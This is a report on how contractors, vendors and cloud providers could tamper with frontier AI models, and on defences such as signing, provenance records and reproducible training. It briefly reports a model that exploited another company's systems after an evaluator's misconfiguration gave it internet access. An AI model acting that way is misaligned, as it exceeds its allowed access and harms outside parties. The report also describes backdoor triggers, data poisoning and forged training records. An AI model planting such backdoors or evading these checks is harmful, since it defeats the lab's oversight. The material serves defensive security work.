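# Tampering Through Contractors in Frontier AI Development: Where It Could Enter and What Would Detect It

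## Who handles a frontier model, and what each party could change

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. These labs contract out much of the work to other firms, which write training examples, rewrite code to make it faster, test models, and own many of the computers that train the models and run them for users. The labs also rely on open-source software that other people maintain. Some of these outsiders have enough access to change a model or how it runs, and doing so without authorization is tampering.

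### Theft and tampering

Someone who steals a model copies its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model does, and the lab's own copy keeps working as before. Tampering leaves the lab with something different from what it meant to build or run. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) use a standard information security scheme that classes theft as a failure of confidentiality and tampering as a failure of integrity. They argue that government and industry have neglected integrity, while theft at least has a published framework of threats and defences from the research organisation RAND.

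The distinction between theft and tampering matters for contractors because theft requires only read access, while tampering requires some form of write access. Even narrow write access may be enough. For example, a freelancer who supplies training examples can influence the model without seeing its weights or anything else secret. On the public evidence, the breach at the data vendor Mercor and the unauthorized access to Anthropic's Mythos model were both failures of confidentiality.

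Banerjee and Aarne divide tampering by its purpose. Sabotage makes a model worse, which ordinary capability tests tend to reveal, while subversion makes it serve the attacker. One form of subversion is the backdoor, in which the model behaves normally until a particular condition, the trigger, sets off planted behaviour. The trigger may be an odd string of characters or a situation, such as signs that the model is working on government software. A tester who does not know the trigger will probably see nothing wrong.

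### From data collection to serving

A lab starts by gathering text and code from the web and from brokers, filtering it, and deciding how much of each source to use. Anyone who can write to the storage could subtly alter this data, and so could a corrupted cleaning tool, according to the Coalition for Secure AI's industry guide, *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025). In one example from the guide, a lab draws 80% of its data from high-confidence sources, 15% from trusted news and 5% from forums. Someone who edited those percentages would change the model without altering any documents. Members of the public can also add to the data, since web crawlers collect what they post.

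Pretraining is the long run in which the model learns from this bulk data. The lab's code and data often sit on a cloud company's machines, and the lab gets back computing time and a series of checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights. The two companies can work closely together. Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips to train and deploy its models, and Amazon says engineers from the two companies communicate almost daily, on everything from low-level optimization to the design of future chips. Open-source maintainers are also involved at this stage, because labs build on shared software frameworks. The Coalition for Secure AI warns in particular about precompiled binaries for specialized chips, which are programs in machine form that an engineer cannot review line by line as easily as source code.

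In post-training, the lab shapes the model's behaviour with smaller, more carefully chosen datasets, and much of this data comes from vendors. A vendor receives instructions and returns examples, ratings or practice tasks. In the job advertisement *MLOps Engineer (JAX, PyTorch, Pallas/Triton)*, Mercor seeks contractors to write and assess engineering tasks and solutions that become training data for a leading lab. In another, *GPU Kernel Expert*, it offers $70 to $90 an hour for reviewing tasks about GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on a graphics chip. The lab uses those tasks both to train and to evaluate its models, so a bad reviewer could affect both the model and the tests used to measure it. Mercor adds that the work involves no access to confidential information, which limits theft but does little to prevent tampering, because the lab is buying the contractors'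 judgements.

Banerjee and Aarne think labs probably vet post-training data less strictly than web data, because labs expect poisoned data to come from the open internet and may underestimate the threat from insiders. They give no measurements to support this.

Optimization makes the model cheaper and faster to run. A contractor receives the model's code, and sometimes its weights, and returns rewritten kernels, a new way of dividing the work among chips, or weights stored in fewer bits (quantization). Gimlet Labs, a San Francisco startup, does this commercially. *Announcing Gimlet's Series B* (Asgar, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company's software traces a model, breaks it into parts, schedules each part on whichever type of chip suits it, and moves the parts as demand changes. SiliconANGLE reports that AI agents and a custom compiler do the rewriting, and that customers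 can use Gimlet's machines or install the system on their own.

Outside testers get access to the model and report their findings. They have little chance to alter the weights, but a tester who hid a result could help a bad model get released. Testers may also control the environment the model runs in. Meta confirmed that a misconfiguration by its evaluator gave its Muse Spark 1.1 model internet access, and that the model exploited a weakness at another company, according to EDRM's *Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment, Configuration and Evidence* (2026). Nobody has called this mistake tampering, but a malicious tester would have had the same control over the setup. EDRM also names Frontier Security, a US testing firm that evaluated Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

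Serving is the last stage, and it continues for as long as the model is in use. A serving provider receives the weights, or runs the machines that hold them, and returns answers to users. Anthropic (2025) announced that Microsoft's addition in November 2025 would make Claude available on all three of the most prominent cloud services. OpenAI uses the chipmaker Cerebras for a fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*, Er (2026) reports that the weights stay on Cerebras's wafer-sized chips while the model produces up to 750 tokens (word fragments) a second, with no loss of quality. Cerebras ran the published comparisons itself, so the evidence that its version performs as well as the ordinary one comes from the company serving it.

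How much a lab sees after the handover depends on the provider's rules. Amazon's documentation from about 2024, quoted in AWS re:Post's *Is there any documentation on how AWS Bedrock can be HIPAA eligible*, describes model makers uploading their models to an escrow account for Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models. The makers had no access to Bedrock's logs or to customers' prompts, which protected customers but also prevented labs from monitoring their own models there. The rules have since changed for some models. In *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS commits to keeping all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days for automated checks. Under the strictest setting in AWS's *Data retention*, Amazon neither stores requests nor shares them with the model's maker.

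### Read and write access

Contracts between labs and suppliers are mostly private, so the table lists the access that each party's work ordinarily requires. Particular arrangements will differ.

| Party | Data | Code | Weights | Running servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data vendor | Read and write: its own examples, ratings and tasks. Rest of the dataset: none | Write: code inside practice tasks. Lab's own code: none | None directly; training carries its data into them | None |
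| Optimization contractor | Read: sample inputs, if it needs them for tuning. Write: none | Read and write: kernels and parts of the inference stack, the software between a request and an answer | Read: if it runs or converts the model. Write: if it returns compressed weights | Read and write: if it hosts the model. Otherwise none, or temporary access |
| Outside tester | Read: its own prompts and the model's answers. Write: test results | Read and write: its own test software | Usually none; read where the lab shares or publishes them | Sends queries; may control the test environment |
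| Cloud or serving provider | Physically able to read and write what it stores, subject to encryption and access rules | Read and write: the parts of the inference stack it operates | Physically able to read and write its copy, subject to the same limits | Read and write |
| Maintainer of open-source code | None directly | Write: its own package. Lab's private code: none | None directly | None directly |

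A lab that counts only people with accounts will miss the risk from software that outsiders write. The maintainers in the bottom row have no account at the lab, but their packages run there with whatever permissions the lab's engineers give them. The Coalition for Secure AI points out that a compromised Python package could silently modify training data. A kernel from an optimization contractor poses a similar risk, because it runs inside the lab's systems long after the contractor's login has expired.

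### What is known about outside optimization engineers

There is little public evidence of named labs hiring outsiders for this work. The best is *The Startup Helping OpenAI Optimize Its AI For Cerebras Chips* (The Information, May 2026), which reported that OpenAI had hired Gimlet Labs to help adapt its models to Cerebras hardware. The report relies on what Gimlet's chief executive, Zain Asgar, "has told people", not on confirmation from OpenAI.

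In *Announcing Gimlet's Series A Raise* (March 2026), Gimlet Labs listed "a top frontier lab" among its customers, without naming it, and thanked them for the chance to run proprietary frontier models on its infrastructure. It added that such workloads "are not typically entrusted to inference providers". If that description is accurate, at least one lab's unpublished model runs on machines that an optimization firm controls, and the firm is both a contractor and a serving provider. The customer may be OpenAI. CRN's *AI Inference Software Startup Gimlet Labs Raises $80M In Series A Funding* places it among the top three labs. According to the recruiting notice *Member of Technical Staff*, Gimlet's engineers work on kernels, memory use and scheduling "across the inference stack".

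Chip companies' work on frontier models is better documented than that of other outsiders. Amazon has described its work with Anthropic, and Anthropic announced in 2025 that it and NVIDIA would collaborate on engineering to optimize Anthropic's models for NVIDIA hardware. Labs also do some of this work in house. SpaceXSI, which develops the Grok models, recruits its own staff for low-level optimization in its job posting *Software Engineer, Kernels/CUDA (C++)*.

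It is harder to tell what freelancers work on. Mercor's *CUDA Engineering Expert* seeks people to analyse and optimize GPU kernels for a project with "a leading AI lab", at $80 to $100 an hour, again with no access to proprietary information. A freelancer can hardly tune a lab's private production code without seeing it, so the work is more likely to be making training data than working directly on the lab's systems, although the advertisement's wording allows for both. Venture Capital Access Online's *Standard Kernel Raises $20M Seed Round* (2026) announced funding for another startup that generates GPU kernels with AI. The funding is evidence of a market and of investors' interest in it, but does not prove that labs buy from the startup.

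There seems to be no public account of whether outside engineers see full weights, whether they can put code into production without a lab employee's review, or how long their access lasts. Those details would determine how much a dishonest engineer could do.

### Whether it has happened

A search found no confirmed case of a contractor tampering with a frontier model. The nearest case involves an outsider with no contract. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator" placed malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, used to train its R1 model, and that users could then bypass the model's safety guardrails. In guidance issued with seven other national cyber agencies, the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) states that adversaries are already poisoning AI training data, but it does not link this to a contractor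 at a frontier lab.

The empty record is weak reassurance. Labs have reasons to keep such an incident quiet, and a successful one might leave nothing to report.

### Three meanings of "undetected"

A lab can accept delivery of a tampered dataset, piece of code or set of weights without noticing anything wrong. Poisoned data can be very hard to catch. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer in which a language model acting as a filter failed to remove the poisoned samples even after researchers told it how the attack worked and what the planted behaviour looked like. Tampered code could also go undetected. According to AI Engineer's *AI Kernel Generation*, Gimlet built an early prototype that compares optimized kernels with their reference versions by symbolic reasoning, and it found errors that numerical tests had missed. Those errors were presumably honest mistakes,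 but a deliberate one could pass the same tests.

A change can also go undetected in later tests, after it has become part of a trained or running model. Backdoors are best at evading these tests. Banerjee and Aarne regard a consistent political slant as fairly easy to find, because an evaluator can ask about politics many times, whereas a backdoor can stay dormant through the whole evaluation.

Finally, a lab may notice the harm but be unable to trace its source. The Coalition for Secure AI observes that it is hard to determine who was responsible for a failure because so many parties collect data, develop models and run infrastructure. The lab can withdraw the model, but it cannot tell which supplier to drop or which of its other models that supplier has handled.

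Several of the proposed remedies use hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file changes. A lab that records the hash of its weights can later recompute it, or ask a cloud company to, to check whether the file has changed. A digital signature also ties a file to a signer, who marks it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that file. Neither tool shows that the contents are good, since a vendor can put a valid signature on poisoned data. The Australian Signals Directorate cautions that such checks verify a file only against its source and do not cover changes made before publication.

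A build is reproducible if an independent rebuild yields identical bytes. If two organisations compile the same source code on separate machines and get the same hash, then neither machine altered the result, unless both altered it in the same way. The Australian Signals Directorate uses the term more loosely, for releasing a model's components with instructions so that users can assemble the model and check the result. In the strict sense, a model's "source" would be its data and training code, and the build would be the training run. Even a perfect rebuild would reproduce the effects of any poisoned data.

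People have proposed four ways to keep contractors from tampering unnoticed. The first is to sign and record every step, so that a swapped file fails a check and every file can be traced to whoever supplied it. The second is to re-run all or selected parts of the training and compare the results with the recorded ones. The third is to give outsiders less access, so that fewer of them can change anything. The fourth is to test the finished model, on the view that what it does matters more than who handled it.

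## The case for signing and recording every step

Software publishers sign their programs so that a customer's computer can reject a copy that someone has altered. Several organisations want AI developers to sign every dataset, program and checkpoint too, and to attach a signed record of where each came from. They include Google, NVIDIA, the Coalition for Secure AI and an industry body called the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF).

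### What the advocates argue

Google (2025) addresses the handovers between the team that trains a large model, the team that fine-tunes it for a task and the team that builds it into an application. The teams may work for different companies, and they pass the model along through a hub, a shared store of model files such as Hugging Face or Kaggle. Someone with access to the hub could alter the weights between stages.

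Unlike testing the model, checking its signature would expose such a change without anyone having to guess what the attacker wanted. Google argues that if developers sign a model during training and verify it before each later use, every user can trust it, provided that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends the claimant model, in which whoever produces a file signs a claim about it. A recipient who trusts the producer checks the signature and, if it is valid, believes the claim. If the claim later turns out to be false, the recipient trusts that producer less. A claim may concern integrity (this model has this hash), provenance (this process made the model from these inputs) or some other property, such as a benchmark score. A signed claim about provenance is called a provenance attestation. Others can act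 on a claim before anyone proves it, so companies that could not produce a formal proof can still use the scheme.

The Coalition for Secure AI says producers should sign early. If a lab signs only at publication, its signature also covers any change an insider made after training ended. Checkpoints need protection too, because a long training run sometimes stops and resumes from the last saved copy. The coalition warns that an insider could alter a recent checkpoint and then force a restart so that training resumes from it. If the lab signs each checkpoint when saving it and verifies the signature before resuming, it will detect the change.

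Hugging Face let developers sign models with GPG, an older signing tool, but few did. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to the work of managing GPG keys, which is laborious and easy to get wrong. The newer signing tools try to remove that work.

### How model signing works

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the model-signing format that OpenSSF and its partners settled on. A model usually consists of several files: the weights, a configuration file, and a tokenizer that cuts text into pieces the model can process. The signing program first computes a hash of each file. For extremely large models, it can also hash portions of a file separately so that many processors share the work.

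The program then lists the files and their hashes in a manifest and signs the whole manifest. If it signed each file separately, someone could pair genuine weights with an outdated configuration, and both signatures would still be valid. The program stores the signature in a separate file next to the model, so developers do not have to change the model's format.

A company can sign with a private key that it keeps for years or with Sigstore, a set of free signing services. With Sigstore, the signer logs in through an existing account, such as a Google account. Sigstore checks the login and issues a certificate that ties the account to a signing key for a short time, so the signer has no long-lived key to guard or replace.

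Sigstore also records each signing event in a public log. According to Google, this prevents an attacker from showing different users different versions of a model. The OpenSSF format does not require a public log, and a lab that wants to keep an unreleased model secret could run a private copy of Sigstore.

Before loading the model, the recipient's software confirms that the signature is valid and that the recipient accepts the signer. It then hashes the files on disk again and compares each hash with the manifest. Any mismatch fails the check. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends checking right after download and again just before loading the model into memory, because someone could alter the files in between. A company can add its own rules to this check, such as refusing models in the pickle format, which can run hidden code when a program opens the file.

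### Recording how a model came about

A signature on a finished model doesn't show how the model was made, so advocates of signing and recording every step borrow three tools from ordinary software.

In-toto is an open-source framework in which each party to a process signs a statement of what it did, including hashes of its inputs and outputs. The process owner can also specify in advance who should carry out each step and in what order. For example, a lab could require that a particular vendor deliver the examples, that the lab's own filter run next, and that only the filter's output enter training. A delivery that skipped the filter would then fail verification.

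SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how far a recipient can rely on such statements. Its levels, as SLSA's *Build* defines them, concern the "build", the step that turns source code into a finished program:

| Level | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how the producer built the file, possibly unsigned | Honest mistakes; forging the record is trivial |
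| 2 | A hosted build service that writes and signs the record itself | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | A hardened service that keeps builds apart and keeps its signing key out of reach of the build's own steps | Tampering during the build |

These levels suit a program that compiles in minutes better than a model that trains for months. Chuvakin (2025) concedes in *Same same but also different* that AI training often consists of ad hoc steps that no central configuration records, and that version control is less mature for datasets than for code.

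The last tool is a bill of materials, a list of a product's components. IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI* describes the AI version as an auditable record of a model's datasets, weights and methods, detailed enough for a user to look up dataset licences, earlier versions and evaluation results. A bill of materials covers what is in a model, as Chaudhuri and colleagues explain, and signed provenance adds a record of how the producer made it.

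For contractor work, the records on data should be the most detailed. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that labs record the exact version and origin of each source, its hashes and token counts, every cleaning step, and the proportions in which they mixed the sources. A lab with such a record could look up which vendor deliveries went into which model, which few other measures would allow.

### Atlas: statements that the contractor cannot write

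If a contractor's own software writes the provenance record, a dishonest contractor can falsify it. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) tried to prevent this in *Atlas* by running each step inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), hardware that isolates a computation and signs a statement of which program it ran.

When a step begins, the Atlas software hashes every input and checks it against known good values in a log. It monitors the step, then records the inputs, software environment, operations and output, and signs the record with a key generated inside the trusted execution environment (TEE). Each record also includes the hash of the previous step's record, so a verifier can trace a finished model back to its data, and a missing or reordered step breaks the chain. The records go into an append-only log, which nobody can edit without being detected.

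The researchers tested Atlas on the fine-tuning of two small models, a BERT language model and a reranker, which sorts search results. Training took less than 8% longer, mostly because of generating records, and caching cut verification time by up to half. They call these tests preliminary. Hardware support for attesting GPUs was still patchy, and they left support for training across many machines to future work. Frontier training uses thousands of accelerators at once, so the 8% figure is a poor guide to the slowdown at a frontier lab.

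Spoczynski and colleagues also exclude physical attacks on the hardware and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing. This exclusion matters when the contractor owns the machines and can open them. NVIDIA's newer GPUs support isolated computing, which may narrow the gap for both training and serving.

### Sentry: checking fast enough to check every time

Hashing a large model takes time, and engineers in a hurry may skip it. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) want to authenticate models and datasets each time a machine loads them, because insiders can reach files in storage. They cite an intern who sabotaged internal models at ByteDance.

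An ordinary processor needed up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, an 8.6-gigabyte model with 1.6 billion parameters. At that rate a one-terabyte model would take about 50 minutes, though hashing files in parallel would shorten this. Sentry moves the work to the GPU. It divides the model into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes many of them at once, and combines the hashes in pairs until one remains. Its fastest design was 11 to 269 times as fast as the ordinary processor, with the largest gains for hash functions that ordinary processors compute slowly. With SHA-256, the hash function OpenSSF's description gives as its example, Sentry was 1.1 to 30 times as fast on the main test GPU, depending on the model and the design.

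Datasets pose another problem, because training software shuffles examples from many suppliers together. Sentry labels each example with its source and keeps a running total of hashes for each supplier. The total doesn't depend on the order in which hashes are added, so Sentry can still check each supplier's signature after shuffling. In one test on text data, authentication took 76% of data-processing time on the ordinary processor and 5% with Sentry. On images, the share fell from 41% to 13%. The extra information made the datasets 5% to 6.5% larger.

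Sentry completes a supplier's total only after the last batch has gone through, so a lab that checked during training would not learn of altered data until the model had trained on it. The software also works only on NVIDIA GPUs, and Gan and Ghodsi tested nothing larger than GPT2-XL. Most importantly, they assume that the people who sign and verify are honest, so a vendor that poisoned its own data would pass the check.

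### A checkpoint goes out for compression

Suppose a lab sends a checkpoint to an outside firm, which compresses it by quantization and sends it back. Quantization changes the weights, so the lab's signature on the original cannot cover the result. A careful lab would want four signatures in this case. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes this as a general burden, since each transformation requires fresh hashes and a fresh signature.

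| Signature | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The lab signs the checkpoint before sending it | The firm received exactly the lab's files | What the firm does with them |
| The firm signs the compressed weights | The holder of the firm's key signed exactly these files | Whether they came from the lab's checkpoint |
| The firm's build service signs an attestation naming the input, tool, settings and output | The service reported this process, and the named input matches the hash of what the lab sent | Whether the report is true |
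| The lab signs the compressed weights after testing them | Its servers load the version that the lab accepted | Whether the lab's tests missed something |

As long as the signers are honest, these signatures prevent anyone else from interfering undetected. If someone swaps the file in transit, or on the lab's storage after acceptance, the signature check fails.

A dishonest firm can plant a backdoor and sign the result. Liu and Tsai (2026) observe in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that its signature on the altered file would be as valid as an honest firm's, and that nothing in the signature links the file to the original weights. If the firm controls the build service, it can also issue a false attestation. To detect the deception, the lab would have to repeat the compression and compare the results, which requires a full record of the inputs. None of the 198 popular repositories of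 quantized models in their sample recorded enough to do this. A draft standard they examined would record hashes of the source weights, the compressed weights and the tool. It would not require a link to the calibration data, the statistics from sample text that guide some kinds of compression, which a dishonest firm could choose for its own purposes.

**Someone steals the firm's key.** The thief can sign a malicious file in the firm's name, and the lab's check will pass. A long-lived key stays useful to the thief until the firm notices and the lab stops accepting it. Sigstore's short-lived certificates leave much less to steal, but a thief who takes over an employee's account can still obtain a certificate in that person's name. The log will then contain an entry that the firm never made, but this helps only if someone at the firm compares the log with the firm's own records in time to warn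 the lab before it deploys the file.

**Malicious code gets onto the firm's build machine.** The firm is honest and still has its key, but the code alters the weights before the machine hashes them. The signature is valid, and neither the firm nor the lab knows about the change. A build service at SLSA's level 3 makes this harder, because code inside one job can neither read the signing key nor interfere with another job. Running the job in a TEE would also help if an intruder had replaced the compression program, since the hardware would report an unfamiliar program. Neither measure helps if the malicious code arrived inside the tool that the firm meant to run, because the attestation would be accurate even though the weights had been altered. Attackers have already published malicious software packages with valid provenance.

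The three cases differ in how much the lab can learn afterwards. A dishonest firm has signed a specific false statement, which the lab could use against it in court. In the other two cases, the firm that signed is itself a victim, and the lab needs the firm's login records and build logs to find out what happened.

### Adoption by late 2026

NVIDIA has gone furthest in public. Since March 2025, it has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its model catalogue, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Anyone can download the signature and NVIDIA's certificate and check a model with free software. But NVIDIA signs just before publication, after training, optimization and packaging, so the signature lets a customer detect changes made after release but not tampering by a contractor who might have worked on those earlier steps.

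IBM signs its Granite models, and said when it announced Granite 4.0 that it had signed all of that version's checkpoints on Hugging Face. As of late November 2026, IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* still called signing "an experimental feature". IBM has gone back to an older method for Granite 5.0 and later, in which users verify a conventional certificate instead of a Sigstore identity.

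Google has tried automatic signing on Kaggle, its model hub. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which the hub signs each model during upload, using the uploader's account, and shows visitors a "signed" status. This requires almost no effort from developers, which addresses the complaint about GPG keys. But because the hub signs the model during upload, the signature provides no assurance about anything that happened earlier.

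A search for published signatures or attestations from other labs found none. Labs that keep their weights private have little reason to publish signatures, because outsiders have no file to compare them with. Such labs may well sign checkpoints internally. An Anthropic employee co-chaired the coalition's technical steering committee when the coalition released its signing paper, so the proposals are known there. In Google's account of its own practice, Chaudhuri and colleagues explain that the company is extending to AI the internal controls it already uses to secure its software.

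Signed records of the development process are much rarer than signed models. The Coalition for Secure AI describes three levels of maturity. At the first, a company signs its finished models. At the second, it also links each model's signature to those of the models and data it came from. At the third, it adds structured records that software can check against company policy. Most of what NVIDIA and IBM publish is at the first level, although IBM has also released machine-readable details of Granite 4.0's models and datasets. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* lists trusted provenance for machine-learning workflows as a future step.

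### Origin and honesty

The main objection to signing is that a signature proves origin but not honesty, and advocates do not deny this. The Coalition for Secure AI acknowledges that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, and tells producers to test their models as well.

They reply that signed records narrow the search for a backdoor's source and assign responsibility. A lab that finds a backdoor can test its signed checkpoints in order, find the first that shows the behaviour, and look at what changed just before it. The lab can then look for other models that contain the same ingredient, which Chuvakin considers one of the main uses of provenance. Google (2023) made a similar point about PoisonGPT, an open model that researchers altered to spread a falsehood and uploaded under a name resembling the original developer's. Such a model would either fail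 verification or lead investigators to whoever signed it.

Signed provenance may also deter some people from tampering because they could be traced. According to SLSA, this should work on people who face legal or financial risk, such as employees who could lose their jobs. An optimization firm with a few large customers fits that description well, but a freelancer working under a false name or an agent of a foreign government does not. A vendor's signature on a dataset identifies only the vendor, so the lab will not learn which of the vendor's hundreds of freelancers wrote the bad examples unless the vendor recorded who wrote each one.

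The reply is strongest once a lab knows that something is wrong. Until then nobody has a reason to go through the records, and the lab may never notice a well-made backdoor. But the records are useful even when nobody suspects tampering, because they list the data, code and settings needed to repeat a step and check whether it gives the same result.

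## The case for re-running the training

A signed record of a training run is only as trustworthy as whoever signed it. Some researchers therefore argue that a claim about training should be accepted only if someone else can repeat the computation and get the same model. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) argues that nobody can audit a trillion-parameter model by reading it, so the only way to audit one is to check that the claimed inputs produce the claimed outputs.

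The idea comes from reproducible builds in free software projects such as Debian. Hatta wants AI developers to meet the same standard and warns that publishing the code, data, weights and training logs is not enough. An outsider who rebuilds the model from them may still get slightly different weights, and then cannot tell whether the difference comes from the hardware or from tampering.

An exact re-run would catch some tampering that signatures miss. If an outside firm, or an intruder on its machines, alters a fine-tuned model before the firm signs it, the signature is still valid. But the weights no longer match what the agreed data and code produce, so a re-run on a clean machine reveals the change.

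*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of an education company that pays a firm to fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The firm might add misinformation, plant a backdoor with a political purpose, or do less training than it promised. An auditor who repeated the training could identify exactly where the firm departed from the specification, and the company could use that as evidence in court.

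### Why honest runs differ

Computers usually store a model's numbers in floating point, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds the result of nearly every operation. The rounding makes the order of addition matter. Srivastava and colleagues give an example with the numbers 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2. A computer adds them in 32-bit precision and then rounds the total to 16 bits:

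- Adding 10.02 and 13.162813186645508 first, and then 0.2, gives about 23.3828144, which rounds to 23.390625.
- Adding 10.02 and 0.2 first, and then 13.162813186645508, gives 23.3828125, which rounds to 23.375.

The true total lies almost exactly halfway between two neighbouring 16-bit values, so a difference of about two millionths can change which one the computer rounds to.

A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of threads, and GPUs with different numbers of processing units split it differently. Delays in fetching data from memory can also change the order of addition. Each rounding error is tiny, but training involves an enormous number of these sums, and every step starts from the weights the previous step produced. Srivastava and colleagues trained two models on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same software, deterministic settings and random seed (the number that starts a random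 number generator). Runs on the same type of GPU matched exactly, while runs on different types drifted further apart as training went on.

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes determinism from bitwise reproducibility. A deterministic program gives the same result every time on the same machine, and a bitwise reproducible one also gives the same bits on different hardware. The paper identifies several causes of disagreement and a remedy for each.

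| Cause | Why results differ | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Order of addition | Each type of chip splits and combines long sums in its own pattern | Use one fixed order on all hardware |
| Fused operations | Some chips compute a × b + c in one instruction and round once; others round after the multiplication and again after the addition | Choose one convention and enforce it |
| Numbers very close to zero | Apple GPUs turn them into zero; NVIDIA GPUs and ordinary processors keep them by default | Turn them into zero everywhere |
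| Random numbers | The same seed produces different sequences on different hardware | Calculate each number directly from the seed and its position |
| Batch order | Changing the number of GPUs changes which examples the model sees at each step | Fix the order of the examples before dividing them among GPUs |

Several of these remedies cost speed, because they stop each chip from working in the way that suits it best.

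### From approximate to exact checks

Early schemes allowed for differences between runs. In *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), the trainer saves checkpoints and records which examples it used between them. A verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and accepts the record if the resulting weights are within a set distance of the saved ones. To save time, the verifier can repeat only the intervals with the largest weight changes, on the theory that forged records contain unusually large jumps. Jia and colleagues argued that a forger would need at least as much computation as an honest trainer.

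The first published attack, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021), followed within months. The forger makes up a series of checkpoints so close together that each gap fits within the threshold. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) found that this attack relied on lax settings. In one experiment, the verifier checked intervals of 100 steps and let the weights differ by 10%, and shorter intervals would have defeated the forgery. But Fang and colleagues also devised attacks that worked across different settings and took far less computation. They found that checking the largest changes helps a forger, who can control which intervals the verifier will pick. They concluded that nobody could build a provably robust version without a better theory of how training works.

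These forgers wanted credit for training they had not done. A contractor who wants to plant a backdoor may have an easier task, because most of the training is genuine and only a small change has to fit within the threshold.

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) tried to establish which data went into a model. Their approach, Proof-of-Training-Data, requires the trainer to derive the random seed from a hash of the dataset. Changing a single bit of the data then reshuffles all the examples, so a forger cannot design examples to push the weights in a chosen direction at a chosen point in training.

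The verifier also uses the fact that a model's error is temporarily lower on examples it has just trained on. For each example, the verifier subtracts the model's error on that example from its average error on unseen text. This difference should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the example. If it doesn't, the trainer probably never used the example. Running the new tests on 1% of the data adds about 1.3% to the compute needed for training.

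Choi and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters. The tests exposed records that joined two separate runs or filled the gap between them with invented checkpoints. Undeclared data was harder to find, because a verifier cannot test the model's memory of examples the trainer never mentioned. When the researchers secretly added 5% computer code to the data for one training interval, the weights changed suspiciously fast, and repeating the interval confirmed that something was wrong. But they acknowledge that the method misses small additions and cannot yet detect inserted backdoors, which may need very little data.

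Srivastava and colleagues returned to exact matching. They call their method "optimistic" because nobody repeats a run unless someone disputes it. The trainer calculates in higher precision than the finished model needs and rounds after each layer, which removes most differences between GPUs. Occasionally a value falls so close to a rounding boundary that two GPUs would round it in opposite directions, so the trainer logs the direction and the auditor copies it. If the trainer's and auditor's final hashes still differ, they compare hashes of earlier checkpoints, halving the disputed stretch each time until they find where the two runs first diverged.

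Srivastava and colleagues' method produced identical weights on three types of GPU for an image model with 23 million parameters and a GPT-2 model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and the log of roundings took up about 20 megabytes per step for GPT-2. A dishonest trainer could falsify the log. They reason that this would only let the trainer choose among models that differ in a few roundings, and that this is too little freedom to plant a particular backdoor, but they leave a full analysis to later work.

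*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) does without the log. Its library, RepOps, performs floating-point operations in the same order on every GPU. The client gives the same job to at least two providers, and if the results differ, a referee narrows the dispute to one training step and then to one operation in that step, such as a matrix multiplication. The referee recomputes only that operation to find out who cheated. If the providers keep 20 checkpoints at each stage of the search, they have to repeat less than 6% of the training to settle the dispute.

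The client gets the right result as long as one provider is honest. If all of them cheat, or all rent machines in the same compromised data centre, the client may accept a bad model. Hiring a second provider doubles the bill, even without the slowdown from RepOps. On an A100 GPU, RepOps made training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model take 67% longer. It could guarantee matching results only for jobs on a single GPU, whereas labs train large models on thousands.

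### OPEN-1B

Gensyn, which developed RepOps, has since extended it to a cluster of GPUs. In September 2026 it released OPEN-1B, a language model that it calls fully auditable. The model has 1.61 billion parameters, and Gensyn trained it on 400 billion tokens of web pages, code, science and mathematics. The run used six servers with eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs each. It took 80,957 steps over 29.5 days, including 1.7 days lost to failures and other engineering problems.

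Gensyn's software first arranges the data into one sequence of text windows, in an order that depends only on the dataset and the random seed. It then distributes the windows across however many GPUs are available. A 48-GPU cluster and a single computer therefore process the same text in the same order.

The GPUs also have to combine their results. Each GPU calculates how the weights should change based on its own share of the text, and the cluster adds these changes together. With ordinary communication software, the order of addition depends on the size and layout of the cluster. Gensyn's version always adds the results of the eight GPUs within a server in the same order, then combines the servers' totals in fixed pairs.

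At every step, the software hashes the data, the weights, the changes to the weights and the optimizer state, which includes the running averages that guide the next update. It saves a checkpoint every 100 steps. Engineering problems forced Gensyn to restart the run several times from an earlier checkpoint, and the team used the hashes to confirm that the repeated steps produced the same results.

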